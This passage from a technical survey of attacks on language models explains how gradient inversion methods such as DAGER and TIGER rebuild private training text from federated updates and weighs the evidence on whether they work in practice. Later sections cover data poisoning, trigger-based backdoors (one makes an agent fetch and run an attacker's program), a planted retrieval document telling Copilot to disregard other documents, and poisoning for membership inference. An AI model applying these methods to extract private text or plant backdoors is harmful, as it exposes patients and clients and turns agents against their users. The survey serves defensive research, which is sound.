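DAGER starts by applying the test to the first attention layer. Each input there depends only on the token and, in some models, its position, so the attacker can compute the inputs for the entire vocabulary. Rounding error keeps even a correct vector from lying exactly in the span, so DAGER measures each vector's distance to the span and accepts those within a small threshold of it.

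Petrov and colleagues illustrate this with a batch of 32 sentences, 391 tokens in all, on GPT-2, whose hidden dimension is 768. The first-layer test cut the candidates for a sentence's first token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. The same test at the second layer left exactly the 32 correct ones.

The second layer's gradient also reveals which tokens belong to the same sequence. Suppose the batch contains the sequences "Nadia has diabetes." and "Omar has asthma.", with each word and full stop as one token. The first layer's gradient shows that "diabetes" and "asthma" are both in the third position, but not who has which illness. By the second layer, attention has mixed the earlier words into the vector at that position. The attacker runs "Nadia has diabetes" and "Nadia has asthma" through the first layer and tests the resulting vectors against the second layer's gradient, and only the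 vector from "Nadia has diabetes" passes.

DAGER builds each sentence this way, one token at a time, and keeps only the beginnings that pass. This works in decoders, the kind of model behind most chatbots, because later tokens don't affect the vectors of earlier ones, which is also why SIPIT works. The attacker only has to run candidates through the first layer and never has to compute a full gradient.

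In next-token training, DAGER misses the last token of each sentence. The model has to predict this token, but no later prediction depends on it, so its upstream gradient is zero. The loss matters little if the token is a full stop, but more if the message ends with an account number. Petrov and colleagues still report ROUGE scores above 99 for this kind of training. Shrikanth and colleagues, who count only complete sentences, report that DAGER recovers none and give the missing token as a reason.

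### How much text one gradient can reveal

The hidden dimension limits the total number of tokens in the batch, not the number in each sentence. Petrov and colleagues tested this on film reviews of typically 14 to 27 words, using GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100. Its word counts are the typical review lengths multiplied by the number of reviews, and the token counts would be somewhat higher.

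| Reviews in batch | Approximate words | GPT-2 (hidden dimension 768) | Llama 2 7B (hidden dimension 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 220–430 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 450–860 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 900–1,730 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 1,790–3,460 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

DAGER's score on GPT-2 drops sharply once a batch has more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions. On a larger version of GPT-2, with a hidden dimension of 1,280, DAGER scored 44 on batches of 64. It tests only the first two layers, so the larger model's extra depth can't explain the difference.

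DAGER's ROUGE scores on Llama 2 ranged from 97.8 to 100 across three datasets and batches of 16 to 128. The paper's headline figure of a ROUGE score above 0.99 (99 on this scale) for batches of up to 128 therefore holds for most of these tests but not all. The largest batches took more than two hours each. On smaller batches, DAGER was faster than earlier attacks, taking 3.5 hours for 100 batches of eight reviews, compared with about 10 hours for TAG and 50 for LAMP, which also recovered far less. DAGER also recovered a 512-token passage from a legal document perfectly, while LAMP's ROUGE-1 on the same task was about 10.

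Larger models expose more text in each gradient because they have larger hidden dimensions. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, a gradient can expose roughly 3,000 words. With Llama 3.1 405B's hidden dimension of 16,384, it can expose about 12,000. A small organisation's fine-tuning batch could easily fall within this range, but a pre-training batch would be far larger. With LoRA, the limit is set by the rank of the adapter, which is much smaller than the hidden dimension.

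### The extra difficulty of encoders

Encoders such as BERT, which many organisations use to classify or search text, let every token attend to every other token in the sentence. From the second layer on, the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker can't confirm the first words without knowing the rest.

Suppose a batch contains eight sentences of 20 tokens, and the first layer leaves eight candidate tokens for each position. In a decoder, the attacker extends eight partial sentences with eight candidates at each step, which takes about 1,280 tests. In an encoder, the candidates form 8²⁰ possible sentences, or more than a billion billion. DAGER uses heuristics to limit the search to at most 10 million sentences.

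It still recovered single sentences from BERT perfectly. With eight sentences in the batch, ROUGE-1 fell to between 37 and 74, depending on the dataset, and was lowest on the longer film reviews. This was better than TAG and LAMP, but far from exact recovery.

Many newer models make the search even harder because they add position information after the multiplication that DAGER exploits. The first layer then reveals which tokens are in the batch but not where they appear. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TIGER* that this leaves about 1.3 × 10³⁵ possible arrangements for two sequences of 16 tokens.

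### Turning the span test into a search

TIGER, published in June 2026, replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail test with a distance that the attacker can reduce gradually. For a vector *z*, the distance is

D(z) = ‖u − Pu‖, where u = z / ‖z‖

Here *P* is the projection onto the span, so *Pu* is the point in the span closest to *u*. In the three-dimensional example, D is 0 for a and b and about 0.82 for (1, 1, 0). Scaling each vector to length 1 stops the search from reducing the distance by shrinking the vector towards zero.

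The attacker starts from random embeddings and adjusts them to reduce this distance, much as in gradient matching. But each adjustment takes less computation because it uses only the early layers of the model instead of the full gradient. The attacker also doesn't need a threshold, which could reject every correct token after a little rounding or noise. TIGER can still recover text from noisy gradients on which DAGER recovers nothing.

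A gradual search loses one of DAGER's advantages, because very few tokens in a vocabulary lie in the span but infinitely many other points do. The average of two embeddings in the first layer's span has a distance of zero, even if it corresponds to no token. TIGER therefore adds up the distances at up to 15 layers. The layers don't preserve averages, so the later hidden states of such a point will usually fall outside the later spans. In tests, recovery improved quickly over the first few layers and levelled off between 10 and 15. At the end of the search, the attacker picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction to the point found.

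For decoders, TIGER recovers one token at a time, making up to 3,000 adjustments from each of 500 random starting points and keeping the best result. It draws these starting points from the typical embeddings at each position in Wikipedia text. Using film reviews instead made almost no difference, which suggests that the attack gained little from the test passages also coming from Wikipedia.

The first tokens need special treatment because nothing comes before them. Several searches can settle on the same first token, so the attacker recovers one sentence repeatedly and misses the others. TIGER penalises first tokens that resemble ones already found. Without this penalty, ROUGE-1 on batches of four fell from 55 to 32 in a test with slightly noisy gradients.

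For encoders, TIGER adjusts the whole batch at once, which makes duplicates a bigger problem. In the example with a and b, two guesses that both recover a would have a distance of zero even though the attacker missed b. TIGER therefore also measures the distance in the other direction, by checking whether the recovered vectors can produce everything in the gradient's span. Two copies of the vector a span only a line, so they fail. When Kalikman and colleagues removed this check, ROUGE-1 on batches of four fell from 72 to 41, and in three of ten attacks all four reconstructions were versions of the same sentence.

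In tests of TIGER's encoder attack on EmbeddingGemma, a 300-million-parameter model from Google, the attacker was given the number and length of the sequences. For a single 16-token sequence, TIGER's ROUGE-1 was 91, compared with 10 for LAMP. For a batch of 16 such sequences, the scores were 60 and 23.

TIGER recovered words better than their order on longer sequences. A single 256-token passage had a ROUGE-1 of 65 but a ROUGE-L of 27. An attacker would see many of the words in a medical record but might not be able to tell which diagnosis belonged to which relative. Kalikman and colleagues suggest using a language model to put the recovered tokens in order, as LAMP does, but this could introduce plausible mistakes.

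The hidden dimension limits TIGER for the same reason it limits DAGER. As the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension, the span fills the space, and every vector's distance from it is close to zero. The gradient still contains a great deal of information. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, the gradient of a single square weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 amount to only about 61,000 bits. The limit therefore applies to the span test, and other attacks can exceed it. In an untied model, the embedding matrix's gradient reveals the tokens however many there are, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered exact sentences from combined gradients with up to four times as many tokens as the model had hidden dimensions.

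## When gradient leakage works in real deployments

Most of the attacks in the previous section begin with a precise gradient from one small batch. Researchers disagree about how often a real deployment gives anyone such a gradient. The case for treating gradient leakage as a practical threat has five premises:

1. Updates computed on private text leave the machine that holds the text.
2. The attacker can separate one participant's contribution from the rest.
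3. The batch behind the update is small enough.
4. The attacker gets the numbers precisely enough.
5. The recovered text is private, and the attacker can tell whom it concerns.

Sceptics dispute all five, mainly on the strength of experiments with images. Most of the replies come from experiments with text.

### Where updates leave the machine

Gradient leakage doesn't work against a service that only answers prompts. It also adds little when a company uploads its files to a provider for fine-tuning, because the provider already has the text and outsiders see only answers. Federated fine-tuning exposes updates, since every participant sends one in every round. Split training also exposes gradients, but the server receives hidden states as well, which can reveal most of the text by themselves.

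An attacker who never receives anyone's update can sometimes calculate one by comparing two versions of the model. In the basic federated scheme, the server averages the participants' gradients into *G* and sends out new weights, θ_new = θ_old − ηG. Every participant holds both versions, so any of them can compute

G = (θ_old − θ_new) / η

With *c* participants, the attacker then removes its own gradient to get the average of the others:

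R = (cG − g_own) / (c − 1)

Suppose one weight goes from 0.500 to 0.497 with a step size of 0.01, so the average gradient for that weight was 0.3. If there are five participants and the attacker's own gradient was 0.7, the other four gradients add up to 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, and their average is 0.2. Shrikanth and colleagues built their attack on this calculation, which requires only what an ordinary participant receives.

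Anyone who can download two versions of an adapter or edge model can do the same subtraction. But it gives a clean gradient only if a single step separates the two versions, and public releases are typically many steps apart. The server's training method also matters. When Shrikanth and colleagues had the server use a version of Adam, which rescales each number in the update separately, their attack recovered no complete sentences. They caution that an attack designed for Adam might still work.

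### The case that the risk is overstated

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the field and concluded that gradient inversion is "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". One of their main objections concerns what participants send. Published attacks often assume a single training step, but real participants usually take several before they report. After *U* steps, the server can calculate only a sum:

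(θ_0 − θ_U) / η = ∇L(θ_0; B_1) + ∇L(θ_1; B_2) + … + ∇L(θ_{U−1}; B_U)

The server knows the starting weights θ_0 but none of the weights in between, so it can compute the first term for a guess but not the later ones. Du and colleagues tested this on batches of four small photographs, using a measure of visual difference and treating any score above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The attack scored 0.019 after one training step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight.

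Du and colleagues also found that attacks did well only on small batches of low-resolution images, and only early in training. For one network, the reconstructions became useless after about 15 of 100 rounds. Even good reconstructions missed the informative details. For example, the attack recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed. Simple processing of the gradients was often enough to stop the attack. In one test, rounding each number to 2 bits stopped it and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Some of the other defences look less attractive, because Du and colleagues counted an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable.

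In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker almost every advantage, with known labels, one training step and mostly a single image per batch. They also strengthened the standard attack so that a failure would be stronger evidence. They tested five modern image classifiers in their usual configurations, and the attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one, Swin-T. When they added a second image to the batch, it recovered only noise. The attack failed completely against three object detectors under normal training.

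The paper acknowledges limits to these results. Each setting used a single target image, and the attacker had no image generator trained on similar data, which can make an attack considerably more effective. Common medical-imaging models also resemble the ones that leaked. Several authors work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software, so they have an interest in the findings, though they have published their attack code.

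Valadi and colleagues reasonably complain that overestimating the risk can do harm. Two Swedish healthcare providers ran a federated pilot that used tables of patient records, rather than images or text, to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended.

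### Why image results don't settle the matter for text

Both of these studies tested only images. According to Valadi and colleagues, so did an earlier evaluation by Guo and colleagues that found the risk overstated. Du and colleagues discuss language models but don't test any. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data.

There are good reasons to doubt that the image results carry over directly to text. The failed image attacks all search for an input whose gradient matches the real one, and such searches also did poorly on longer texts. The more successful text attacks rely on the vocabulary being finite. DAGER can check each token in the vocabulary against the span of the gradient, but photographs have no comparable list of candidates. Adding a second image to the batch was enough to protect the most vulnerable modern classifier, whereas DAGER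 recovered batches of dozens of film reviews.

The finding about early training may not transfer to text either. The main attacks on text target pre-trained models, so they don't depend on the network being barely trained. But most tests of these attacks use the first round of fine-tuning, and later rounds could be harder to attack.

Du and colleagues add that most text attacks target classifiers, while real language models usually learn to generate text. This was a reasonable criticism of the early work, but DAGER has since worked against models trained to predict the next token, and it attacks decoders more easily than encoders.

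The objections about deployment are harder to dismiss. Local training steps, rounding, noise and combined updates affect attacks on every kind of data, and only tests on text can show how much they protect text.

### Recovering text from a combined update

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, which is roughly what another participant can already calculate. Many people have treated this summing as protection in itself.

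Shrikanth and colleagues' attack shows that mixing participants' contributions can fail to protect their text. The attacker is an honest-but-curious participant who wants the other participants' text. In the main test, four others each contributed 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, for a total of 128 sentences and up to 2,048 tokens. The span test is useless at that size because the Pythia model used has a hidden dimension of only 768.

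The attacker first uses the gradient of the embedding matrix to list the tokens that occur in the combined text. The attacker then works out their order from the gradient of the output matrix, which turns hidden states into token scores and has one row per token. The gradient of a token's row is a sum of the hidden states that came just before that token in the private text, plus a background term that the attacker can largely filter out. The attacker runs a partial sentence, such as "Her biopsy came back", through the model and compares the resulting hidden state with the gradient of the row for "positive". If the two point in similar directions, "positive" probably came next. The model's next-token probabilities help the attacker choose between close candidates.

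This produces a large pool of sentences, most of them wrong. To check one, the attacker computes the gradient it would have caused and compares it, token by token, with the combined gradient. If the sentence was in the batch, each of its tokens should appear at the same strength. A common word such as "the" fails this check because other sentences also contributed to its gradient. The attack therefore accepts a sentence if at least three of its tokens match at nearly the same strength and one of them is close to the end. Sentences with rare words, including many names and figures, should be easier to confirm.

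The step that makes the attack work on large batches is subtraction. Once the attacker has confirmed a set of sentences, it removes their gradients from the original:

R_new = R − Σ β_x ∇L(x; θ)

Here β_x is the strength at which the sentence *x* was present. If "biopsy" occurred in two sentences and the attacker has removed one, what remains for "biopsy" comes only from the other sentence, which the attacker can now confirm too. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false positives.

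The attack can handle more tokens than the hidden dimension because it checks candidate sentences using a wider layer. A token that occurs fifty times counts only once towards that layer's limit. Recovery still falls as the input grows. With 512 shorter sentences, the attack recovered 41–43%, and with much larger inputs the share approached zero. It is therefore a threat to a federation of a few hospitals or law firms, but much less of one to a network of thousands of phones.

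### How far the result extends

The 100% precision reported in the paper's abstract holds for the main tests but not for long passages. On emails of up to 64 tokens, 80% of the sentences the attack accepted were correct, and at 96 tokens 67% were.

The results are also much weaker on common model designs. The main tests used Pythia and GPT-J, which run their attention and feed-forward layers in parallel. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the feed-forward layer comes after attention, which mixes the tokens before the attacker can separate them. Shrikanth and colleagues had to switch off part of the attack for these models. The reduced version recovered one to three of 128 sentences from GPT-2, depending on the dataset. From Mistral 7B it recovered seven of 32 film-review sentences, even though the batch was far smaller than the hidden dimension. An attack built for these designs might recover more.

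Shrikanth and colleagues found that the earlier attack DAGER recovered no complete sentences, even from small batches, but this result doesn't show that DAGER is harmless on such batches. The DAGER paper reported near-perfect scores, and Kalikman and colleagues measured ROUGE-1 scores of 86–94 for the attack on clean gradients from batches of one to eight. Much of the conflict comes from the last token, which DAGER misses in next-token training and which Kalikman and colleagues left out of their scores. Shrikanth and colleagues also recorded a zero whenever DAGER's search reached 10 million candidates.

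### Adapters

The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues assumes full fine-tuning because it needs the gradients of the embedding matrix, the output matrix and a feed-forward layer. Participants who use standard LoRA freeze all three and send only the adapter. LoRA also limits the span test to about one short sentence at rank 16.

The sceptics have a stronger case when participants send only part of the gradient. Du and colleagues argue that this severely restricts the attacker, and the strongest passive attacks on text do lose most of their input. *MineGrad* (2026) attacks LoRA fine-tuning, but Kalikman and colleagues list it among attacks in which a malicious server alters the model to increase the leak. Participants who inspect the model they receive may notice the change, but a small clinic that runs whatever the server sends probably wouldn't.

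This doesn't make adapters safe. An adapter for a single large matrix can still contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, far more than it takes to specify a few sentences, but the known passive methods can't easily use those numbers to recover text.

### Batch size and local training

Du and colleagues point out that pre-training batches are far too large for any known attack. The dispute is about fine-tuning, where a batch may hold only a few documents.

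In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested small batches under more realistic conditions than earlier work. Their attack, GRAB, targets BERT models that classify sentences. The participants froze the embedding matrix and used dropout, which switches off random connections in the network at each step to prevent overfitting. An attacker doesn't know which connections were off, so even the correct text gives a gradient slightly different from the shared one. GRAB therefore estimates the pattern of dropped connections along with the text. It also rearranges the recovered words and keeps the orders that fit the gradient best.

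On single sentences of five to nine words, GRAB reached a ROUGE-1 of 88 and a ROUGE-2 of 64, compared with 76 and 36 for LAMP. Estimating which connections dropout had removed helped most on a larger BERT model, where it raised ROUGE-1 from 65 to 85. Participants couldn't protect themselves by using more dropout, because a rate of 0.4 made the classifier useless.

GRAB works almost as well without the labels and sentence lengths that LAMP's attacker had. When the attacker knew only the length of the longest sentence in the batch, GRAB's ROUGE-1 was 81 for batches of two sentences and 54 for batches of 32. With 32 sentences, the attacker recovers about half of the words and fewer than a third of the word pairs, so they would learn the subject of many messages but often not who did what.

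*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets larger batches and longer texts. Its "aggregated" gradients combine up to 128 examples from a single participant's batch, and the server sees this combined gradient directly. SOMP uses the gradients of separate parts of the first attention layer to choose likely tokens, then builds candidate sentences from those tokens. It picks the sentence whose gradient best fits the observed one, subtracts that gradient, and looks for the sentence that best fits the remainder. Shrikanth and colleagues also use subtraction, but they check each sentence before accepting it and then generate new candidates from the remainder.

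Li and Li tested GPT-2, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, and found that SOMP beat DAGER, LAMP and GRAB when a batch contained several texts. Its lead was largest on long film reviews. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered no exact sentences with SOMP, but they wrote their own version because they had no access to the original code. Recovering exact sentences is also a stricter test than ROUGE, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

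There is less evidence on the effect of local steps, which greatly weakened the image attacks. Shrikanth and colleagues report the same recovery in 20 configurations with different numbers of steps and learning rates, but they formally describe each participant as sending a single gradient computed at the starting weights. If the learning rates were low, the weights would barely have moved between steps, and the sum of the gradients would have been close to a multiple of one gradient. A participant who makes several passes over thousands of records, at a learning rate high enough to change the model, would be much harder to attack.

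### Rounding, pruning and noise

Small numerical errors in the gradients make many attacks fail, but they are not a reliable defence. Kalikman and colleagues tested gradients stored at 16 bits per number instead of 32. DAGER's score fell to zero, but the score of their own attack, TIGER, fell only from 99 to 95. They did not test TIGER against the much coarser 2-bit rounding that protected images.

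Pruning, in which a participant sends only the largest gradient values, produced a similar contrast. When participants removed 75% of the values, LAMP's ROUGE-1 on single sentences was 28 and one version of GRAB scored 80. That version still scored 67 with 99% of the values removed, although the classifier performed much worse at that level. Other versions of GRAB recovered almost nothing, apparently because they didn't account for the pruning, so testing a defence only against attacks that ignore it is a weak test.

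Clipping shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set length. It had almost no effect on the image attacks in Du and colleagues' tests, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered the same 100 sentences with and without it. This is expected because clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, and Shrikanth and colleagues' attack estimates the strength of each sentence anyway.

Random noise is more effective. Kalikman and colleagues added it to every number in the gradient of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and attacked batches of 16-token passages. The table shows TIGER's ROUGE-1 score for each standard deviation of the noise. DAGER scored zero at every noise level.

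| Passages in batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

TIGER scores above 70% with noise of up to 0.001 only for a single passage, a limit missing from the claim in the paper's introduction. With eight passages the score was 19, which may be little better than guessing common words. Encoders were even more sensitive to noise. On EmbeddingGemma, the lightest noise cut the score for a single passage from 91 to 48, and for a batch of 16 it removed TIGER's advantage over LAMP.

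Kalikman and colleagues describe these as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy. The noise resembles the kind used in differential privacy, but it doesn't provide a guarantee, which also requires a limit on how much any one record can contribute. The paper reports neither clipping, which would set that limit, nor a privacy budget (ε), which measures the guarantee's strength.

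Feng and colleagues calculated privacy budgets for their own BERT experiments, with clipping. Noise of 0.001 gave an ε of about 11 billion. Noise of 0.05 still gave an ε of about 2.4 million, even though it ruined the classifier. One record can change the odds of any outcome by a factor of up to e^ε. That factor is already about 22,000 when ε is 10, so an ε in the millions sets no useful limit. The two studies scale their gradients differently, so these figures can't be applied directly to TIGER, but they show that noise can look substantial without providing a meaningful privacy guarantee.

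The tests also stopped below the noise level that would noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on a set of questions, its accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they ran the attack. An operator might be able to add that much noise and lose little accuracy, at least on a similar task. TIGER would be worth testing at that level.

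Shrikanth and colleagues' attack on other participants recovered nothing at any noise level they tried. Its first step looks for nonzero rows of the embedding gradient, and noise makes every row nonzero, but this weakness is specific to their method. DAGER failed in the same way, and TIGER then recovered text from gradients with the same noise, so a version of the attack that tolerates more noise seems likely.

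### Whether the text identifies anyone

A high reconstruction score doesn't always mean a loss of privacy. Du and colleagues give the example of an attack that recovers "The cat is on the mat" as "The cat is on the hat". Mistakes can also mislead an attacker. Li and Li show DAGER changing a review's "lack of choreography" to "lack of money", and report that it often merges texts with similar openings. In a batch of medical letters, such merging could attach one patient's diagnosis to another patient's name.

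The attack on other participants avoids most of this when its checks work, because it accepts only whole sentences that agree with the gradient. It recovered names, telephone numbers and a home address exactly from one combined update on 128 sentences from the Enron emails. Another sentence mentioned an appointment with a named doctor but did not identify the patient.

Enron may be an easy case, however. Pythia's training data includes a collection of Enron emails, so Pythia, which helps put the words in order, was probably trained on some of the test messages. In the same setting, the attack recovered 123 of 128 Enron sentences and 117 of 128 from medical papers, another type of text in Pythia's training data, compared with 100 from the film reviews. Memorisation can't explain the whole result, because the attack still recovered 48 film-review sentences without using Pythia to measure fluency.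 It recovered none without the gradient of the output matrix. Truly private records would still be a fairer test.

The attacker's role also affects what the recovered text reveals. A server operator who receives separate updates can tell which organisation sent each one. A participant working from the combined update can tell only that a sentence came from one of the others, unless there is only one other participant or the sentence names a hospital or a client.

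## Poisoning and adversarial perturbation

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker only observes or queries a service. Poisoning and adversarial perturbation involve tampering. An attacker who poisons a service changes what its model learns or what its databases store, and the effects appear later, often for many users. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to one input at use time, chosen to make the model fail on that input without altering the model itself.

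Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into data poisoning, where the attacker adds or alters training examples, and model poisoning, where the attacker changes the model's parameters, for instance by sending a doctored update in federated learning. They call perturbation attacks "evasion".

### Cases near the boundary

A false document in a retrieval database is hard to classify as poisoning or adversarial perturbation. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, don't count it as poisoning, because it acts when the model answers a question and doesn't change the model's weights. But a single document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it, so it has more in common with poisoning than with a change to one input.

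They tested such documents on Copilot for Microsoft 365, using a fictional company where a saleswoman writes a false report to get a regional operation closed. The false report failed on its own because the assistant gave an executive both the false and the real figures, with a link to each. The attack worked once the report also included an instruction to disregard other documents. In another test, a document still altered the assistant's answers after it was deleted.

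A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read. It works through its meaning, so the attacker doesn't have to keep the change small. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a separate class of attack, and *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places it at deployment, while poisoning mainly occurs during training. An instruction hidden in a web page is a prompt injection when an assistant reads the page. If a crawler collects the same page for a training dataset, the instruction can also act as poison.

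Slightly altering a number in a log line is an adversarial perturbation if a model reads the line once to diagnose a fault. It is poisoning if the service keeps the line as an example for later diagnoses or fine-tunes on it.

### Poisoning that degrades a model

The crudest form of data poisoning adds bad text to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. If *p* is the poisoned share of the training tokens, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

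Δ(p) ≈ C · pᵃ

They prove that the exponent *a* would normally be 2 if the loss changed smoothly with the amount of poison, *p*. Poisoning shifts the weights in proportion to *p*, and because the loss is flat at the best weights for clean text, a small shift raises it only in proportion to the square of the shift. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues reproduce this in a simplified model of learning from data with rare extreme values. In one setting of that model, the exponent is 0.6, so a tenth of the poison would still do a quarter of the damage. Their experiments used larger shares of poison than studies of targeted attacks do, so they don't show how a few hundred documents would affect a model's general quality.

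### Backdoors and the 250-document experiment

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor because they seldom include the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use.

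Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

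Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose this mostly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

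With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model still learned the backdoor, even though it saw over 20 times as much clean text. This is likely because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution.

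In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

The pre-training experiments covered only two simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive chatbot safety training, or whether an attacker could get 250 documents into a real dataset.

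### Getting the documents into the data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a poisoned web comment would end up in a training dataset. They simulated the comments and didn't post any. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

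0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Most of those attempts would fail because the pages have no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, assuming moderators removed nothing and the crawler visited every page.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison like that used in the 250-document experiment, but left about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose in place.

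### A backdoor that survives further training

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, designed to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer.

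They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request could contain. The table shows how often the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| Model size (parameters) | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
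|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works produces high figures. If every prompt carried the same risk, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. However, an attacker who can wait for many users needs only one success. Models trained on clean data never issued the command, and clean and poisoned models performed almost identically on capability tests.

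This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts. The gibberish result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for every kind of backdoor.

The most effective documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, documents that imitated conversations with an agent reached only 3.2%. Ordinary prose is harder to recognise as poison, which makes filtering more difficult.

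The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable at every stage, while Graf and colleagues found that instruction training removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. But Graf and colleagues had planted a preference for one company over a competitor, without any trigger, and most of their models were smaller than Hu and colleagues'.

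Searches for backdoors in finished models have worked poorly. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) searched a 1.4-billion-parameter model from a 2023 competition, with full access to its weights, and found strings that set off the backdoor about 99% of the time. However, the search's recall of the triggers the organisers had planted was only 0.17, against a baseline of 0.14. An auditor could therefore train the model to ignore a trigger found this way and leave the attacker's own trigger working.

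Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's commands before they run, for example by requiring human approval for risky ones. This works regardless of what triggers the backdoor, but it wouldn't catch a backdoor whose only effect is bad advice, since there is no command to block.

### Poisoned client updates

In federated learning, a participant can poison the shared model without altering anyone else's data. *FedLNS* (2026) describes a participant who replaces the correct next tokens in its training text with wrong ones, trains on the result and submits the update. A participant can also submit an invented update. If nine of ten participants send an update of 0.1 for some weight and the tenth sends −5.9, the average is −0.5, so the tenth participant has reversed the direction of training for that weight.

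The usual first defence is to limit the size of each update. If the server limits every value to between -0.2 and 0.2, the attacker can only pull the average down from 0.1 to 0.07. But an attacker can still shift the average a little in every round.

Detecting the attacker is harder with language models, because an update can contain billions of numbers and honest participants' updates also differ a lot. *FedLNS* proposes checking only changes in the normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden states and have few parameters. Such checks require the server to see each update separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Participants who use secure aggregation to protect their data from the server therefore make a malicious member harder to detect.

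### Poisoning that makes a model leak

An attacker who can add to the training data may also be able to learn more about other people's records in it. For membership inference, the attacker needs the model's behaviour to depend as much as possible on the victim's own copy of the target record. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Truth Serum* that adding more copies of the record doesn't work, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the victim's copy was there.

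Their simplest example is a classifier that labels a record by a majority vote of the most similar training records. Suppose it uses three, and the attacker wants to know whether Nadia's record, correctly labelled "positive", is in the training data. The attacker adds two copies of her record, one labelled "positive" and one "negative", and a nearly identical record labelled "negative". Querying the classifier with Nadia's record then reveals with certainty whether it was in the data. If it was, the three closest matches are the original and its two copies, and "positive" wins by two to one. If it wasn't, all three votes come from the attacker's records, and "negative" wins by two to one.

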